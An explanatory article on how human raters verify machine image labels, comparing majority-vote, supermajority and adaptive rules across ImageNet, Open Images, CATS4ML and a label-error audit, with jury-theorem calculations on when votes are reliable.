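# Checking machine image labels with human raters: majority votes, disagreement and ambiguous labels

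## How machines label images and why people check the labels

An image classifier is a computer program that labels what is in a picture, such as a bird, a pizza or a graduation ceremony. To find out how often it is right, its makers compare its labels with answers that usually come from people. Several people look at the picture and a proposed label and vote on whether the label fits, and the makers score the program against the winning answer. This works well for a sharp photograph of a cat, but less well when the voters cannot tell two breeds apart or disagree about what a word covers.

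Raters vote on image-label pairs, each consisting of one image and one label claimed to apply to it. The pair is a more useful unit than the image because a program can be wrong about one image in several ways. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of ring-shaped breads that people call bagels and a machine labels "doughnut". The photograph paired with "doughnut" is a false positive because the machine reported a doughnut that isn't there, and the same photograph paired with "bagel" is a false negative because the machine missed the bagels.

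### Choosing among thousands of labels

The simplest classifier answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture contains a bird. Most systems in this field estimate the probability of each of many labels for one picture, and this probability is called the confidence score. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, call these systems large label space models. If the builders set a cut-off at 0.5, every label with a higher score becomes a machine label, and a low score counts as a prediction that the thing is absent. The same picture can be labelled "animal", "zebra" and "grass". Some tests allow only one answer per picture, the label with the highest score.

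Multimodal language models, which take in pictures and write text, can answer with any phrase, so their answers have to be matched to labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) listed 1,000 permitted labels in the prompt and asked for one of them, but some answers still fell outside the list. The accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, was 43.4% when those answers were counted as wrong and 52.7% when each was replaced with the permitted label closest in meaning.

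### Open Images: the machine proposes, people check

Google first released Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs, in 2016. According to *An Update to Open Images* (Ferrari, 2017), a computer vision model labelled every training image in the first release, and people checked labels only on a separate set of 167,000 images.

*The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of Flickr photographs that were collected without a list of things to look for, so the labels had to be added afterwards. By the fourth version there were 19,794 possible labels, including "animal", "Pembroke welsh corgi" and "love". Nobody can keep that many in mind while looking at a picture, so classifiers proposed labels and raters answered yes or no to each one. For the validation and test images, which are used to measure models rather than train them, one classifier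 scored all the labels and raters checked every label that scored above 0.5. For the training images, the team used dozens of classifiers and drew proposals from low scores as well as high ones, so that raters would also see things the models had nearly missed.

Crowd workers, whom Google could not train, voted on each image-label pair in groups of seven. Google's own trained raters voted in groups of three on difficult labels such as "ginger beer" and worked alone on easy ones, so a "human-verified" label may rest on one person's answer. In the validation and test sets, raters confirmed about 1.47 million proposed labels and rejected about 750,000, roughly a third of the total.

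*Overview of Open Images V7*, Google's description of the dataset's seventh version, reports about 167.6 million machine-generated labels, which have "a substantial false positive rate", and 61.4 million labels that people have verified. Multiplying the number of images by the 20,638 labels then in use gives about 189 billion possible image-label pairs, and people have judged only roughly one in three thousand of them.

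Google also says in its description that verification practically eliminates false positives, which is a strong claim for labels that often rest on a single vote. It does not say the same of false negatives. Raters see only the labels that a model proposed, so if every model missed a canoe in the background, no rater would be asked about it.

### ImageNet: the search query comes first

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built ImageNet, for years the standard test of image classifiers, by starting with labels and looking for pictures to fit them. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges them by kind, and typed those synonyms into image search engines. (A 2009 ImageNet poster lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr.) For "whippet" they also searched "whippet dog", and they repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches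 returned over 10,000 candidate pictures per concept, but only about one search result in ten was accurate at the time.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then cleaned up the results. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures, a definition of the concept and a link to Wikipedia, and picked the pictures that contained the concept, even if other things were in view.

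The raters did not always agree. In an example from Deng and colleagues, six raters judged whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. Three said yes to the first picture, four to the second and all six to the third. A majority vote adopts the answer that more than half of the raters give, so it accepts the second and third pictures and reaches no verdict on the first, which is tied. It also makes the two accepted pictures look equally certain. A soft label preserves the difference by recording the share of yes votes, here 50%, 67% and 100%.

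ImageNet required a "convincing majority" of votes, and the size of that majority varied by concept. At least ten workers voted on each picture in an initial sample. The team used those votes to calculate how likely a picture was to be right after a given combination of yes and no votes, then collected votes on each remaining picture until that likelihood passed a threshold. Two yes votes with none against gave 97% confidence for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat".

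The search query had already set each picture's label, so workers could only keep the picture or throw it out. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues tested how this affected the labels. They took 10,000 pictures from the widely used 1,000-label version of ImageNet and gathered about 14 possible labels for each, mostly from the guesses of ten models. They then asked new raters the original question about each label. For nearly 40% of the pictures, raters accepted some other label at least as often as the official one.

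Part of the problem is how raters are asked about labels. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and a rater who sees a small wiry dog with the name of one breed, and doesn't know the other 23 are options, will tend to accept it. When Tsipras and colleagues showed raters the plausible labels side by side and asked for one per object, the raters chose substantially fewer labels than when they judged each one separately.

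Deng and colleagues had reported that an independent group judged 99.7% of the pictures correct in a sample of 80 mammal and vehicle concepts. The two results are compatible, because people can accept a label shown next to a picture and still be ready to accept three others. But the vote was a weak filter when a search returned something closely related to the thing wanted, and the word from the query often stayed on the picture. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled images and estimated that about 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong.

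### Four reasons for a conflict

Researchers score a machine's labels against reference labels, often called "ground truth". When the two conflict, the machine may still be right. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined each of the 676 apparent mistakes their model had made on a part of ImageNet to which earlier researchers had already added extra valid labels. After a panel of five reviewed them, 298 no longer counted as mistakes, because the machine label was right or arguable or the reference label was at fault.

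Their examples show different kinds of conflict. In one, the reference label is "dough", but the model labeled the picture "jigsaw puzzle". The model's label is wrong, perhaps because the pieces of dough are shaped a little like puzzle pieces. This is a machine error, meaning a machine label that conflicts with a correct reference label.

Another picture has the reference label "bee", but the insect is a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. The model correctly answered "fly" and was marked wrong because of a label error, meaning that the reference label does not fit the image.

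A picture with the reference label "tape player" also contains a cassette, so the model's answer, "cassette", was also correct. A picture to which several labels correctly apply is called a multi-label image. Such images are common, and Tsipras and colleagues found objects from two or more classes in over a fifth of their pictures. The reference label also does not reliably name the main object. In 650 of their 2,156 multi-object pictures, most raters chose a different main object. In one typical case, a picture of a soldier was labelled "pickelhaube" after the soldier's spiked helmet, but the raters chose "military uniform".

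The title of Vasudevan and colleagues' paper refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel, which has the reference label "dough" and the machine label "bagel". The dispute is over when dough starts to count as a bagel, not over what the photograph shows, so a sharper photograph or a more careful rater would not settle it.

All four look the same in the scores, as one lost point each, but they call for different responses. A machine error is a reason to improve the model, and a label error is a reason to correct the dataset. The cassette needs a second label. There is nothing to correct for the bagel unless somebody first decides what the word should mean. A person has to look at the picture to tell these cases apart. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an audit that built much of this choice into its questions by letting workers pick the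 given label, the model's label, both or neither.

The review confirmed 378 of the model's mistakes. The panel rated about 41% of these as major, meaning that a person who understood the labels would find them obviously wrong.

### Confident and wrong

Conflicts can be found only where a reference label exists, and most image-label pairs in a collection like Open Images have none. Someone therefore has to choose which pairs raters check. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, sends raters the pairs for which the model's confidence is low. It finds the known unknowns, the cases where a low score indicates that the label may be wrong.

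Unknown unknowns are cases where the model is confident and wrong. Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), trained a classifier on pictures of zebras, birds and trains and then gave it a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier labelled it "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. It had no label for aeroplanes, and because its confidence was so high, uncertainty sampling would not have selected the picture.

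Checking pages at random does not help much if errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose that one page in a thousand contains hate speech and that the filter is right 95% of the time on pages of either kind. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 will contain hate speech, and the filter will miss one of them. To find that one, checkers must read all 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 harmless ones that the filter wrongly flagged.

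They instead paid people to find the classifier's errors. Players on Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong, and trusted judges decided whether they had succeeded. The first designs worked poorly. Players initially had to wait minutes or hours for a result. Once they could see the classifier's answer immediately, they looked for the errors that were easiest to find, which were harmless pages flagged as hateful. Some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The team then split the task in two, so that players searched for missed hate speech separately, and paid more for errors the classifier made with greater confidence, up to 50 cents for an error made with full confidence.

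For the hate-speech classifier, 27% of the players' submissions were pages it had labeled wrongly, compared with 9% of the pages in a conventional check. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. The conventional check deliberately included more low-confidence pages than a plain random sample would. The kind of error matters more than the number, and in a quarter of the errors that players found, the model had been fully confident that an offensive page was harmless. The errors players found also formed patterns, since a new model could learn to classify them, which would be hard if they were isolated cases. Training on the errors from one method helped little with the errors from the other, so the players had found kinds of error that the conventional check had missed.

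People have an advantage here because they know things that were never in the training data. Someone who knows that aeroplanes have wings can guess that a bird detector might mistake one for a bird. However, inventing pictures is harder than finding web pages, and Han and colleagues doubt that it is realistic to ask workers to produce images that a model gets wrong. They used software to search an existing collection, comparing the pictures that the model treats as similar with the pictures that people describe in similar words. Google's CATS4ML challenge (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) instead had people search Open Images for image-label pairs that machines get wrong.

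Either way, people still have to confirm that the machine was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that every case had a yes-or-no answer that nobody would dispute once it was known. That assumption is safe for an aeroplane labelled "bird" but not for the unbaked bagel, and a search for pictures that confuse machines will also find many that people disagree about.

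## Turning votes into verdicts of correct, wrong or ambiguous

Researchers must decide how many votes make a label correct and how to classify an image-label pair that gets fewer. The same votes can make a label correct under one rule and wrong or ambiguous under another. CATS4ML used a separate verdict for ambiguous cases, whereas an audit of ten well-known test sets counted a label as wrong unless most raters chose it.

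### From submission to verdict in CATS4ML

CATS4ML, Google's search for machine errors in Open Images, ran online from January to April 2021. Aroyo and Paritosh, who announced the challenge, asked for unaltered photographs "that humans can reliably interpret" but that many models would confidently misread. Participants scored points for an image-label pair if the raters' votes contradicted the average score from several models.

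The organisers limited the search to 23 labels: eight objects such as "canoe" and "muffin", nine roles and professions such as "nurse" and "coach", the events "funeral", "graduation" and "Thanksgiving", and three abstract concepts such as "smile". They avoided sensitive subjects but wanted labels that differed in how open they were to interpretation. They thought "athlete", for instance, could mean different things in different cultures.

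Only ten people took part, eight from academia and two from industry. They submitted more than 14,000 pairs, of which 13,683 came from Open Images and used one of the 23 labels. Removing duplicates left 10,668. Participants could pick whichever labels they liked, and "bird" made up 26% of the final set.

Parrish and colleagues then showed every pair to 19 professional raters, seven in the United States, seven in India and five in Canada. The raters saw one picture at a time and chose among three answers, which for the label "bird" were "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell". The raters had no special training for the task, because the researchers had added the pairs to a general labelling system the raters already used. Raters spent an average of 5.6 seconds on each pair.

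A second panel of 14 raters, seven in the United States and seven in India, judged 8,326 of the pairs. These were the pairs where the first panel had disagreed substantially, or where the answer of at least one of six vision models had differed from the panel's majority. The new raters saw a machine's answer and judged whether it was correct. If the machine had answered that there was no bird and a rater called that wrong, Parrish and colleagues recorded a yes for "bird". The change of wording shifted some answers, but they pooled the votes of both panels for the final verdicts.

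A pair is a clear yes if at least 66% of the raters answer that the label applies, and a clear no if at least 66% answer that it does not. Every other pair is ambiguous. A clear verdict requires 13 of the 19 raters on the first panel, or 22 of the 33 on the two panels together. A pair can therefore be a clear yes even if 11 of the 33 raters answered no or unsure.

These verdicts only establish whether the label fits the image, so the researchers still have to compare them with the machine's answer. If the raters clearly said no, the machine's "bird" is a false positive, and if they clearly said yes, its "no bird" is a false negative. If the verdict is ambiguous, the researchers can't call the machine right or wrong.

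Of the 10,668 pairs, 4,300 (40.3%) were a clear yes, 2,264 (21.2%) were a clear no and 4,104 (38.5%) were ambiguous. The totals conceal large differences between labels:

| Label | Clear yes | Clear no | Ambiguous | Share ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation | 49 | 3 | 3 | 5.5% |
| Chopsticks | 108 | 702 | 67 | 7.6% |
| Athlete | 630 | 14 | 123 | 16.0% |
| Muffin | 19 | 428 | 92 | 17.1% |
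| Canoe | 63 | 488 | 382 | 40.9% |
| Lipstick | 451 | 20 | 465 | 49.7% |
| Bird | 1,305 | 43 | 1,433 | 51.5% |
| Thanksgiving | 9 | 7 | 78 | 83.0% |
| Coach | 9 | 19 | 187 | 87.0% |
| All 23 labels | 4,300 | 2,264 | 4,104 | 38.5% |

For "chopsticks", participants mostly submitted pictures without chopsticks, and the raters could see that. For "bird", by contrast, raters almost never agreed that a picture showed no bird, but in about half the cases they did not agree that it showed one either. The difficult pictures included a painting of a bird, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. For "coach", raters reached a clear verdict on only 28 of 215 pictures, probably because a coach on a sports field can look much like any other adult there.

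The counts only partly support the idea that raters agree about objects and disagree about events and professions. "Graduation", an event, had the smallest share of ambiguous pairs, perhaps because gowns and caps are easy to recognise, while half of the pairs for "lipstick", an object, were ambiguous.

Participants picked these pairs because they suspected an error, so the 38.5% does not estimate how much of Open Images is ambiguous. A random sample would presumably contain many more plain photographs, such as birds on branches. The figure also depends on which labels the ten participants preferred. If each of the 23 labels counted equally, the ambiguous share would be about 44%.

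A participant's suspicion does not establish that a machine was wrong, since all six models agreed with the raters on 1,784 of the 6,564 pairs with a clear verdict. The 38.5% measures how often a search for machine errors turned up a pair that could not be counted as either an error or a correct answer, even with up to 33 people voting. That is a high rate for a challenge that had asked for pictures people could interpret reliably.

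### Split votes and unsure votes

A pair can miss the 66% mark because raters contradict each other or because many of them cannot tell. One "lipstick" picture is an example of contradiction. Over the two panels, 17 raters answered that lipstick was present and 16 that it was not, and nobody was unsure. (The panels leaned in opposite directions. The first favoured yes by 13 to 6 and the second favoured no by 10 to 4.)

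Unsure votes can make a label ambiguous even when no rater agrees with it. On the first panel for a picture labeled "smile", nine raters answered no, ten were unsure and none said the person was smiling, so the 66% rule made the pair ambiguous. On the second panel, 13 of 14 raters answered no, which brought the total to 22 no votes out of 33, the minimum for a clear no.

Unsure votes have this effect because they stay in the total used to calculate the percentages. If 12 of 19 raters answer yes and the other seven are unsure, the yes share is 63% and the pair is ambiguous. If the researchers dropped unsure votes first, the same pair would be a unanimous yes. Neither method is obviously right. Keeping unsure votes gives each one the same effect as a vote against the leading answer. Dropping them treats unsure raters as if they hadn't voted, so a verdict could rest on only three or four people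 who felt able to answer.

"Unsure" was the most common answer on the first panel for 2,039 pairs, or 19% of the total. (Parrish and colleagues report 21.5%, which does not match their own counts.) Of the pairs that went on to the second panel, 3,673 had been ambiguous after the first. The 2,039 are very likely among them, which would make "unsure" the leading answer in more than half of the first panel's ambiguous verdicts. Much of the ambiguity in CATS4ML therefore comes from raters declining to judge, and it would be misleading to call it "disagreement".

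The difference affects how the pair can be resolved. One of the pictures with many unsure votes shows a festive meal that might be a Thanksgiving dinner. Another shows people in white coats who might be physicians or might do other work that requires a lab coat. The date of the meal or the name of the workplace would settle the matter, but the photographs don't show either, so asking more raters won't help. With a picture of a roast chicken, everything relevant is visible, and the open question is whether the label "bird" should include a cooked chicken.

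The votes are only a hint about which kind of problem a picture has, because some raters also answer "unsure" when they can see clearly what is there but don't know whether the word covers it. A dataset preserves this hint if it stores the shares of yes, no and unsure votes instead of only the verdict "ambiguous". A task that offers only yes and no doesn't collect it. Parrish and colleagues expect that pictures with mostly unsure votes would produce disagreement in such a task, since raters who cannot tell would have to choose yes or no.

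### An audit that counts disagreement as error

CATS4ML began with people looking for machine errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, instead used a model to look for errors in the reference labels of ten commonly used test sets: six of images, three of text and one of sound.

Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so the team first narrowed the search with a method called confident learning. A model estimates the probability *p*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) that picture *x* belongs to class *j*, without having trained on that picture. The method then sets a threshold *t*<sub>j</sub> for each class, equal to the average of *p*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) over all pictures labelled *j*. A picture labelled *i* counts as a probable *j* when *p*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) is at least *t*<sub>j</sub>. If it passes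 the thresholds for several classes, it counts only for the most probable of them.

Suppose a model gives "cheetah" an average probability of 0.6 on pictures labelled "cheetah". That average is the threshold for the class, so a picture labelled "tiger" counts as a probable cheetah if the model gives "cheetah" 0.65. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be more confident about some classes than others. Counting these mismatches across the test set gives an estimate of the share of wrong labels. If the estimate is 10% of 50,000 pictures, the method flags the 5,000 in which the probability of the given label is furthest below that of the most likely alternative.

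Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged picture, or a random sample where too many were flagged. They saw example pictures of the given label and of the model's label, in random order, and chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. There was no "unsure" option. The whole exercise cost $1,623.

The threshold was three of five. A given label that three workers chose was a "non-error", and everything else was an error of one of four types. For ImageNet, where the model had flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation pictures, the results were as follows:

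| What at least three of five workers chose | Type | Pictures | Counted as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The given label | Non-error | 2,524 | No |
| The model's label | Correctable | 1,428 | Yes |
| Both labels | Multi-label | 597 | Yes |
| Neither label | Neither | 293 | Yes |
| No answer had three votes | Non-agreement | 598 | Yes |

The four kinds of error add up to 2,916 pictures, or 5.8% of the ImageNet validation set. Across all ten test sets, the audit found an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rates for image sets ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to an estimated 10.1% for QuickDraw, which contains doodles by players of an online game. On average, the workers' votes confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors.

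When workers cannot agree on a picture, the 66% rule in CATS4ML classes the pair as ambiguous, while the audit counts the given label as an error because it did not get three votes. The audit's rule is a sensible way to list labels worth checking again, where including a correct one does little harm. It is less satisfactory for counting wrong labels, because "the workers could not agree that this is a tiger" is a weaker finding than "this is not a tiger".

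Counting non-agreement as error affects some datasets more than others. Pictures on which the workers reached no majority account for about a fifth of the ImageNet errors, but for 32 of the 54 errors behind the headline rate of 0.54% in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

The audit requires three votes out of five, or 60%, while CATS4ML requires 66%. An answer would need four votes out of five to meet the CATS4ML threshold, so applying it to the audit would turn some of the non-errors and some of the correctable errors into ambiguous pairs. Requiring unanimity would be stricter still, since all five workers agreed on the model's label for only 468 of the 1,428 correctable ImageNet pictures. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, later repeated the voting on nine of the test sets and could not reproduce the majority verdicts in three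 of them.

### How a "both" vote can count against a label

In the audit, a "both" vote does not count as support for the given label, even though the worker who casts it accepts that label and adds another one. The 597 ImageNet pictures with a majority for "both" are included in the 2,916 errors. The audit's written rule can be read differently, since under it a picture is an error only if fewer than three workers agree that it has the given label.

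If two workers choose the given label and three choose "both", the audit counts the picture as a multi-label error even though all five accept the given label. In CATS4ML, where raters judge one label at a time, the same five people would produce a unanimous clear yes.

Mixed votes are harder to classify. Suppose two workers choose the given label, two choose "both" and one chooses the model's label. Four of the five accept the given label, but no single answer has three votes. Northcutt and colleagues do not say how they classify such a picture. If they always treated "both" as a separate answer, as the counts for multi-label pictures suggest, this picture would be a non-agreement error.

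The given label on a multi-label picture is true, but one reason to count the picture as an error is that a model can lose a point for correctly naming the second object, such as the cassette in the tape player picture. Leaving out the multi-label and non-agreement pictures reduces the ImageNet error count from 2,916 to 1,721, or 3.4% of the validation set.

The same distinction matters even more for the audit's largest estimate. The workers had seen only flagged pictures, so the team asked experts to review 1,934 ImageNet pictures, about half of them unflagged. The experts looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds on each picture, while the workers had spent five. At least two experts judged each picture. They agreed on 77% of the pictures and settled the rest by discussion.

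The experts found errors in 16% of the unflagged pictures. Because 89% of the validation set was unflagged, this adds about 14 percentage points to the original 6%, and Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the true figure is closer to 20%. But more than half of the errors in the unflagged pictures were multi-label. Counting only pictures whose given label does not fit brings the total down to roughly 10%, close to the 12% that Volkov and colleagues estimated by relabelling. The 20% figure is therefore about twice the share of ImageNet labels that are false.

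The experts' review also revealed a weakness in offering workers two labels. One picture had the given label "tick" and the model's label "scorpion". It shows a camel spider, which is neither, but the workers accepted "scorpion". On the flagged pictures that both groups judged, workers chose the model's label in 24.7% of cases and experts in 17.7%, while experts chose "neither" more often. The workers seem to have picked the better of the two labels when neither was right. Workers and experts still found almost the same overall error rate in these pictures, 42.2% and 41.4% respectively, so the quick vote was better at detecting wrong labels than at finding the right replacements.

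The team counted all four types as errors but treated them differently when scoring models. They corrected the labels on the 1,428 correctable pictures and removed the other 1,488 from the test, on the grounds that nobody could say what the right answer was. Of the remaining pictures, 2.9% had originally carried a wrong label. The audit therefore has two error rates for ImageNet, 5.8% with all four types counted and 2.9% with the uncorrectable pictures removed. The second method is close to how CATS4ML treats its ambiguous pairs.

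These corrections hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the whole test, but they changed it drastically on the 1,428 correctable pictures alone. There, ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last place to first, and the much larger NASNet fell from first to 29th. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning a dataset's systematic labelling mistakes. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries came second and 28th.

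### Adding raters until they agree

Both studies set the number of raters per picture in advance. This wastes votes on easy pictures, where the nineteenth rater adds little to the eighteenth. ImageNet's makers had avoided this by collecting votes until a label was probable enough. A simpler version stops when the raters agree.

In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) used such a rule to study image generators that confuse the meanings of a word. Given the prompt "bat", a generator may draw an animal, a piece of sports equipment or a mixture of the two. Crowd workers ticked every meaning of the word they saw in each picture.

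Three workers first judged each picture. If their agreement was below 0.7, the system added more workers, up to a total of nine, and it lowered the required agreement to 0.6 once there were eight. If agreement is the share of workers who give the most common answer, two out of three (0.67) is not enough, so the first three workers must all agree for a picture to pass at that stage. Later it can pass with three of four, four of five, five of six, five of seven, five of eight or six of nine.

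Workers' answers counted as agreeing only if they matched exactly. Workers judging a picture for "pot" could choose among a flower pot, a teapot, a saucepan and a boiling pot. If one worker ticked only the saucepan and another ticked both the saucepan and the boiling pot, the system counted them as disagreeing, even though both had chosen the saucepan. Agreement under this rule is harder to reach than agreement on a yes-or-no answer.

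Even so, the workers settled 94,954 of 104,450 pictures, with an average of 4.2 votes each. The other 9,496, about 9%, had no agreement after nine votes, and the researchers marked them "not aggregated". That category resembles the ambiguous pairs of CATS4ML, but the two rates are not comparable, because nobody had selected the generated pictures for difficulty and workers found at most one meaning in the great majority of them. Kaskov and colleagues concluded from the unsettled pictures that they could not treat the human answers as ground truth for this task.

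The drawback of an adaptive rule is that the order of the votes can determine when voting stops and therefore what the verdict is, whereas a fixed panel gives the same verdict in any order.

### One photograph under several rules

In an invented example, a photograph of a small cake has the reference label "muffin", and a model has answered "cupcake". Nine raters answer in turn: muffin, cupcake, muffin, cupcake, neither, muffin, muffin, muffin and unsure. Five accept "muffin", three reject it and one cannot tell.

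| Rule | Votes it uses | Verdict on "muffin" |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 of 9 accept it (56%) | Correct |
| CATS4ML's 66% rule | 56% accept it, 33% reject it | Ambiguous |
| The audit by Northcutt and colleagues | First five: 2 muffin, 2 cupcake, 1 neither | Label error (non-agreement) |
| The adaptive rule of Kaskov and colleagues, adding one rater at a time | First eight: 5 of 8 accept it (62.5%) | Correct |
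| The same rule, with the last two raters swapped | All nine: 5 of 9 accept it (56%) | Not aggregated |

The last two rows come from the same nine people. In the original order, agreement reaches 62.5% with the eighth vote, which is enough at that stage, so voting stops before the unsure rater's turn. If the unsure rater votes eighth, agreement is only 50% and a ninth vote is needed. That vote raises agreement to 56%, which is still too low, and there is no tenth rater. If three of the people who chose "muffin" had come first, voting would have stopped after those three votes with a unanimous result.

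The audit's verdict also depends on who was on the panel. Its five workers included all three people who rejected "muffin". A panel of the five who accepted it would have unanimously found no error.

The score of the model that answered "cupcake" varies less than the table suggests. In a test that allows one label per picture, the model loses a point if a simple majority decides on "muffin". The audit calls the photograph a label error and CATS4ML calls it ambiguous, but both would leave it out when scoring models, so "cupcake" would count neither for nor against the model.

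## What a majority vote can establish

A majority vote does not show that its verdict is right. The standard argument that majorities tend to be right comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its modern form. The argument assumes that a right answer exists, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. If these assumptions hold and groups have an odd number of voters, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

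Suppose five raters judge whether a picture shows a muffin, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which raters are right. The total is 0.837, so the majority is right 84% of the time. The same sum gives 78% for three raters, 87% for seven and 97% for nineteen. Small panels are common. Wong and colleagues cite a review that found that 57% of the experiments in papers from a language-processing conference collected three ratings per item.

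### What happens when a premise fails

If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among five raters is right 32% of the time, and one among nineteen is right 19% of the time. Adding raters makes the result worse because the common mistake becomes more likely to win. If each rater is right exactly 50% of the time, the majority is also right half the time, however many people vote. The three test sets in which Wong and colleagues could not reproduce the majority verdicts may be close to this case, since the votes there looked random.

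Having raters work alone prevents them from copying each other but does not guarantee that their votes are independent. They still look at the same photograph, follow the same instructions and have often learned the same meanings for words. Dietrich and Spiekermann call such shared influences common causes. These influences usually make mistakes cluster, because a picture that misled one rater will probably mislead the next.

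Suppose, for example, that five pictures in six are easy, and each rater is right about them 80% of the time. The sixth is misleading, like the camel spider that workers took for a scorpion, and each rater is right about it only 20% of the time. Raters are still right 70% of the time on average, but when one rater makes a mistake, the picture is more likely to be a misleading one, so the chance that the next rater is right about it falls from 70% to 53%.

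A majority of five is then right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and a majority of nineteen is right 83% of the time instead of 97%. No panel can be right more than 83.3% of the time (five in six), because a very large panel is almost always right about the easy pictures and almost always wrong about the misleading ones. In the general version of this result, the limit is the share of cases in which the evidence leads voters toward the right answer, plus half the share in which it leads them toward neither answer.

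In the example, the raters' mistakes are independent within each kind of picture, since nothing else connects them. But the competence premise then fails for the misleading pictures. If we average over all the pictures, the competence premise holds again, but the mistakes are no longer independent. Dietrich (2008) argued that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both premises at once. Recruiting raters from different backgrounds may reduce the mistakes that come from a shared understanding of a word, but it does little about a photograph that misleads everybody.

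The remaining premise, that a right answer exists, seems to hold for a photograph of a cat. It also holds for the possible Thanksgiving dinner, although even a huge panel may get the answer wrong. But whether a roast chicken is a bird depends on what the question means. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a similar problem in presidential elections, where the question might be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Condorcet's argument can apply once somebody has settled what the question means. Until then, it makes no sense to say that a rater is "right 70% of the time" about it.

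A picture can also have several correct labels. When raters judge labels one at a time, as they did in the study by Tsipras and colleagues, a majority for one label is not evidence that the other labels are wrong.

### The supermajority as a test

Even when there is no right answer, the votes can show roughly how many people would say that the label applies. The panel is then a sample, like the respondents in an opinion poll, and a rule such as the 66% threshold in CATS4ML tests whether the wider population of raters largely agrees. The test can wrongly return a clear verdict when people are evenly divided, or "ambiguous" when most of them agree.

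The chance of the first mistake is easy to calculate if nobody answers "unsure". With people divided 50:50, each of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sequences of 19 votes is equally likely. A clear yes needs at least 13 yes votes, and 43,796 of the sequences (8.35%) have that many. A clear no is just as likely, so the rule returns a "clear" verdict 16.7% of the time.

With five raters, a clear verdict needs at least four matching votes. Of the 32 possible sequences of yes and no votes, six contain at least four yes votes and six contain at least four no votes. If all sequences are equally likely, the panel reaches a clear verdict 37.5% of the time.

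If 80% of people would say yes, the chance of a clear yes from five raters is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.737. With nineteen raters, a clear yes takes at least 13 yes votes, and the chance is 0.932. Five raters would therefore miss the agreement 26% of the time, and nineteen would miss it 7% of the time. The table gives the chance of a clear yes for other shares and for the 33 votes that many CATS4ML pairs received.

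| Share of people who would say yes | 5 raters (4 votes needed) | 19 raters (13 needed) | 33 raters (22 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| 60% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| 70% | 53% | 67% | 73% |
| 80% | 74% | 93% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

Panel size also changes the effective threshold, because votes come in whole numbers. Under the 66% rule, a panel of five needs four matching votes, or 80%. A panel of three needs only two (66.7%), which is the same as a simple majority, so it can never find a pair ambiguous unless someone votes unsure.

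Unsure votes make a clear verdict less likely. If one person in ten would answer "unsure" and the others are evenly divided, the chance that 19 raters return a clear verdict falls from 17% to 7%.

Raising the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. If a panel of 19 needed 15 votes instead of 13, it would return a clear verdict on an evenly divided pair only 2% of the time, but it would recognise 80% agreement only 67% of the time, down from 93%. Adding raters can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it costs more.

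The reliability of a clear verdict also depends on which pairs people submit. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs divide people evenly, and that 80% of people would say yes to each of the other 100. A panel of 19 would return a clear yes for about 75 of the divided pairs and 93 of the others, so 45% of its clear yes verdicts would be for divided pairs. If there were 100 divided pairs and 900 of the others, the figure would be about 1%. Clear verdicts therefore call for caution when people have assembled a collection by looking for difficult pictures.

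For pairs near the threshold, the verdict depends largely on chance, and a single vote can change it. If 66% of people would say yes, a panel of 19 returns a clear yes 52% of the time, and two separate panels would give different verdicts about half the time.

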